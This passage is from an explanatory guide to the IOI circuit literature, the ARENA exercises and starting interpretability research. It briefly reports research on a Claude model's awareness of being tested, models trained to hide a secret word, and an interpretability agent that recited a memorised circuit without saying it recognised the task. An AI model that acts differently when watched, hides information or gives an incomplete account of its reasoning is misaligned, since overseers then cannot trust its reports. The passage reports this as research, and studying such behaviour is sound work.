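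| Indirect object appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does far better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The published circuit keeps the duplicate-token heads' output only at S2, the second "John", because ordinary IOI prompts have no other repeat. On the new prompts, the ablation removes the signal that "Mary" repeats but keeps the one for "John", which effectively gives the circuit the answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the circuit. Wang and colleagues' early mistake was similar, since their ablation also left in information that helps with the task.

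Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on these prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when the indirect object appears twice and 20 when it appears three times. The new circuits' logit differences were about 77% of the model's. The published circuit's heads therefore generalise well to these prompts, but its list of connections doesn't.

### One circuit or many

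The published circuit is an average over prompts, and different prompts may use different mechanisms. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. They used 15 templates with the names in both orders, and kept only the prompts that the model got right.

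In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. Many of the signals were the same in both groups, but name mover 9.9 received very different ones. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses that mark to find it. When the indirect object comes first, this cue doesn't help, and 9.9 relies on more general signs of parallel structure. These descriptions of the signals are only suggestive, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals sampled from GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical check. The split by name order doesn't depend on the descriptions, and it would not show up in Wang and colleagues' averages, which combine both orders.

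In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that very different circuits can each do the task. They searched for subgraphs of GPT-2 that work with every other connection set to zero, and penalised each search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. Removing either subgraph from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%. Only 11 connections appeared in the results of all 20 searches.

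Chen and colleagues also found a subgraph with just three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so its role here seems odd. With no connections into its queries or keys, it presumably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the logit of every name in the prompt, with the largest drop for the name that occurs twice. If so, this subgraph solves the task by counting, without S-inhibition heads or regular name movers.

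A subgraph's success at the task is therefore weak evidence that it works the way the model does. How much the circuits differ also depends on what the search rewards. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when the search rewarded only the right answer, and by 34% when the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution. These results show that a circuit can perform well without being unique, but not that all the alternatives matter equally in a normal run.

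### The model's mistakes

An explanation of a model should also account for the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the published circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit chose the right name on most of the prompts that the model got wrong. This mismatch has little effect on the average logit difference, because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts.

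Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors. They added 63 entries, each a head at a particular position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts that included 225 errors. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the subject's name reproduced 20.4%.

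Many of the recovered errors depended on which object was being given. For 107 of the 137, the circuit produced the right name again when Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". Much of this effect passed through the S-inhibition heads. The published account has no role for the object, so it could not have predicted these errors.

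### What stays the same across models

Evidence also suggests that the general account of the circuit holds up better across training and model sizes than the list of heads. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed IOI and other simple tasks through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that filled a given role could change during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The same types of component also appeared in models of different sizes after similar amounts of training.

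This is compatible with most of the later findings because it describes the models in less detail. Models may generally detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other one, but differ in which heads do this and what signals they use. Franco and colleagues found such a difference in Pythia-160M, which belongs to the model family that Tigges and colleagues studied. Its circuits grouped by the wording of the template, while those in GPT-2 small grouped by the order of the names.

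### What a learner can claim

If a learner's path patching picks out the published heads, the learner can say that the code works and that the method gives the same result on GPT-2 small with this kind of prompt. That is worth establishing, but it adds little support for the published explanation, because a replication that uses the same ablation and prompts will repeat any errors they cause. Matching the heads also can't show that the circuit is complete or that no other circuit would pass the same tests.

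## What the exercise teaches, and how to move on to new research

### What the learner practises and what the course supplies

Both replications give practice in saving and overwriting a model's activations, choosing comparison prompts that isolate one fact, and working out what a patching score means. These skills carry over to most work on model internals. But the learner has not chosen the behaviour, the prompts or the metric, and has known where to stop because the published indirect object identification circuit has 26 heads. A researcher on a new problem has to make those choices without knowing whether they are good.

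Callum McDougall's account of writing ARENA's IOI set shows how many choices he made for the learner. He started from Neel Nanda's demo notebook and took the rest from the paper, replicating most of what he needed over one intense weekend. He already knew the outline of the circuit from a talk and had explained it to students at another bootcamp. Most of the coding went into path patching, which he found had many variants, some complicated. He combined them into one function that could reproduce the paper's minimality scores.

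McDougall then rebuilt the notebook as exercises. He put the simplest variant first (patching from a component to the final residual stream), tried to make each exercise test one idea, and turned the places where he had got stuck into hints. The instructions tell the learner which variants are needed and in what order they make sense, which McDougall had to work out himself. A learner who wants more practice at such decisions can start from the notebook and the paper, as McDougall did, and open the exercises only when stuck.

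The biggest decision was the choice of task. In a post accompanying the paper, the IOI team called their preference for easy, clearly visible cases "streetlight interpretability". They thought that an algorithmic task, because it has discrete steps, was more likely to involve discrete components they could find, and that a single circuit was more likely to produce most of the behaviour.

Later researchers have picked IOI for similar reasons. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose it partly because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a literature to compare results with. A learner's next project will probably go much more slowly if it has none of these advantages.

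### Evidence on what people learn

The most direct figures come from the 26 people who completed ARENA's May and June 2026 run. They rated their confidence out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 4.3 to 7.9 for circuit identification, and rose less, from 3.7 to 6.3, for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

Nine of the 26 named interpretability as their favourite part of the course, more than chose any other part. But several found the pace of that week too intense, and some said they and others had got through only about half the material. One asked whether ARENA should emphasise mechanistic interpretability less, given the industry's changing priorities.

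The survey had no skills test and no comparison group, so it can't show what participants could do afterwards or how much they would have learned alone. They guessed that the week's content would have taken them 2.4 weeks on their own. A significant minority also said afterwards that they had underestimated themselves in the first survey, which would exaggerate the gain.

It is also hard to attribute the gain to IOI, because the same week covered sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and several other topics. Some participants may never have opened the IOI set. A former participant and teaching assistant who wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* recalls, in the discussion under it, having five or six large notebooks for the last three days of the interpretability week and working on only two.

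The proposal would replace ARENA's teaching with four one-week research sprints, after an optional week on research engineering. Applicants would already need to know the notebooks' content. The author argues that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained and come with tests that show whether an answer is right, whereas researchers have to make decisions under uncertainty. Another past participant agreed, saying that solving the set problems had done little for their research and that the main benefits had been confidence and contacts.

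One of ARENA's organisers replied that sprints would probably be more effective for people who already knew the material. But people generally struggle to work through it alone, so a programme that required this would have trouble finding applicants. Another commenter expected that organisers would have to hand out specific projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. The organisers would then be making many of the decisions that the sprints are supposed to leave to participants. A staff member at ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA, liked the idea as a next step after such courses but not as a substitute.

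Nobody in this exchange had data comparing the two formats. The participants disagree less than it first appears, since none of them claimed that the notebooks teach people to choose problems or design a study. In practice, a learner working alone has to decide how soon to move on from the notebooks.

### When to stop

Nanda advises newcomers to move on to research after at most a month on all the basics, including coding a transformer from scratch. He warns them not to expect to feel that they have finished. In the same advice, last updated in September 2025, he calls ARENA's set 1.2 essential, especially its first three sections, and recommends 1.4.1 because it teaches causal interventions.

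He reasons that people get feedback on some research skills much faster than on others. You find out within minutes or hours whether an experiment's code works. It takes weeks to find out whether you are prioritising the right experiments, and months to find out whether your ideas are any good. He suggests learning the fast skills first and getting around the slow ones, for instance by extending a published paper instead of inventing a project. The two replications train mostly fast skills, so a third or fourth replication of the same kind would probably add little.

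Next he prescribes two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Some of his suggestions extend a paper. For example, a learner could take the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, and look for that direction in another model. Others are open-ended, such as trying as many methods as possible to extract a secret word from a model trained to hide it. He wants learners to try both kinds, and to change their approach if two hours of exploration have taught them nothing. Learners then move on to sprints of one or two weeks, and at the end of each they should drop the project unless it is going very well.

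None of his starter projects involves finding another circuit of attention heads. He lists such work among the field's past fads, though he still thinks activation patching is worth learning. He argues that researchers who found such a circuit often had nothing further to do with it, because the heads did not have clear individual meanings. There are now enough examples that a new circuit has to reveal something non-obvious about the model.

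His doubts go beyond circuits. He used to be excited about completely reverse-engineering models but now considers that dream "basically doomed". He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure and a very long tail of minor heuristics. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how his team has changed course and now tries to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model knows that it is being tested. In that work, simply adding a vector to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

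This is one team's judgement, and other researchers were still publishing on the IOI circuit in 2026. Much of that work, however, uses IOI as a familiar case for testing methods rather than aiming to find the circuit. Nanda's change of mind is a good reason not to spend months looking for another circuit like IOI, but a much weaker reason to skip the exercise, which he still recommends.

### AI assistants and a memorised answer

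An AI assistant can write most of the code for both exercises, so the learner has to decide which parts to do by hand. ARENA used to advise people to work without code-completion tools, partly because working out the exact matrix multiplications in attention builds understanding. When McDougall announced new material in early 2026, he said that some of this still held, but that he now leaned towards more people using language models to get through the material faster and completing only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Nanda's stricter advice, from 2025, is to use a chatbot as a tutor on ARENA's exercises but not to copy and paste code.

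The parts of these replications most worth writing by hand are probably those where a mistake still produces a plausible plot. These include the offset in the induction score, the prompts used for mean ablation, and the choice of what to freeze in path patching.

A further problem with IOI is that some models have memorised the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave it the components of several published circuits and had it run experiments to work out what each component does. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well. They then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, and it listed the heads by number and described their roles. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the experiments.

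The list had the right name movers and S-inhibition heads, but it wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. Head 1.4 is not in the published circuit, and 2.2 is a previous-token head, a role the list also gave it. A learner can catch both errors with the test on repeated random tokens.

Memory does not fully explain the agent's performance. Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the output of its experiments, and its accuracy fell substantially when more than 70% of the output was scrambled, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. With less scrambling, its accuracy barely changed, either because it was relying on memory or because it could still detect the real pattern.

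Reproducing the IOI circuit is weak evidence that an agent can do interpretability research. It can also be weak evidence of a learner's ability, because an assistant may explain what a plot should show before the learner has thought about it. Writing down a prediction and the reason for it before each patching run helps, but working on a question whose answer the assistant can't recite helps more.

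### Changing the model or the task

The easiest way to find such a question is to change only one part of the replication, such as the model, the task or the prompts. If the result differs from the published one, the learner knows where to look for the cause.

GPT-2 medium is a natural first choice of model. Wang and colleagues briefly examined it and found that some of the heads directly affecting the output did not attend to the two names, which suggested something more complicated than in GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did the full analysis in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and found the same kinds of components. The most interesting difference was in the negative heads, which lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small. The one active negative head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the subject and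 lowers that name's score, which helps the model. It was the most important head for the logit difference.

Merullo and colleagues then kept the larger model, GPT-2 medium, and changed the task. GPT-2 small was too poor at the new task to study. In their version of Colored Objects, the prompt gives one worked example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

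Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for IOI and for Colored Objects, and found that 25 out of 32 were the same. That figure depends on the cut-off, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. The main difference was in what guides the heads that copy the answer. Inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong name in IOI, while "content gatherer" heads direct them to the object the question is about in Colored Objects. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. It stayed at 49.9% when they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

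The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their effect across all the colours, including the right one. If they suppressed only the wrong options, as they do in IOI, the model should do better. To test this, Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave this way, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The adjustment presumably relies on the experimenter knowing which colours are wrong, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model. But the result is much better evidence than the overlap figure that the two tasks share a mechanism, because the prediction could easily have failed.

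Moving to a different architecture is a bigger step. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 370-million-parameter version of Mamba, a recurrent language model without attention heads. They could still ablate and patch whole layers, because Mamba's layers also add their outputs to a residual stream. To find which layers move information about the names between positions, they used activations from corrupted prompts to block that movement in every layer. They then unblocked one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of unblocked layers they ended up with included layers 15 and 39 of the model's 48.

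They also had to change the prompts, because the task with two names was so simple that the results were misleading. In their version, three friends go to the office, two of them give someone a necklace, and the model has to name the third. Because the model, the method and the prompts all differ from the original, any of the three could explain a disagreement with the GPT-2 small results. Mamba was a good subject for a research project but would be a confusing first variation.

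### Changing the prompts, and searching first

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, so there is a good chance someone has already tried any given change. In 2026, a reader of the IOI paper noticed that its three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names repeat. The reader posted an experiment comparing prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with matching prompts in which a neutral word like "Cedar" replaced the second "Mary".

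Across 128 pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. The model preferred the right name on 94.5% of these prompts and 95.4% of the controls. The duplicate-token heads responded strongly to the repeat, directing more than half of their attention back to the first "Mary". The S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John".

This is a well-designed small project. Each pair differs in a single word, either result was plausible beforehand, and the post clearly states what it leaves open. But its main observation, that GPT-2 small usually succeeds when both names repeat, was not new. Wang and colleagues had tested such prompts in a later section of the same paper, and in 2024 Nainani and colleagues had traced how the model handles them.

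A literature search would also have pointed to a better question, which is whether the S-inhibition heads are mostly unaffected by a repeated name that doesn't refer to a person. The extra mention lowered the logit difference by 2.32 in Wang and colleagues' experiment and by 1.37 in Nainani and colleagues', about ten and six times the drop in the post. In both of those experiments, the repeated name is the subject of its own sentence, as in "Mary was happy", while in the post it is part of the name of a park. The three experiments used different templates, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

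A learner could test this by putting both kinds of repeat into the same templates and patching the S-inhibition heads. The prompts should balance the order of the names, because Nainani and colleagues found that the model does better on doubled-name prompts when the indirect object comes first.

Published lists of open questions also go out of date. Wang and colleagues suggested GPT-2 medium and the doubled-name prompts as future work, and later researchers have taken up both. Wang and colleagues also mention smaller checks that they skipped for lack of time, such as examining whether the duplicate-token heads' query and key weights match a token with an earlier copy of itself. This check would suit someone who has just finished the replication, provided a search shows that nobody has done it.

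### Signs that a project has become new research

The clearest sign of new research is that the answer is unknown, meaning that a search doesn't find it and an AI assistant can't recite it. The learner should also be able to say what result would prove the idea wrong. For example, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso noticed that layer 39 of Mamba seemed to store each name one position late. Either an earlier layer had shifted the names, or layer 39 was shifting them itself with its convolution, an operation that mixes neighbouring positions. Different parts of the convolution would matter under each explanation, so the researchers ablated the parts separately. The results favoured the second.

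New work also needs a simple baseline. Merullo and colleagues used random heads as theirs. Without that comparison, the drop to 35% might have meant only that blocking any heads in those layers hurts performance. A finding that the first MLP is crucial needs a similar check on unrelated text, because that layer may matter on every input.

A very small project can meet these standards. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but experiments by Haklay and colleagues' agent did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, which is enough to question the label.
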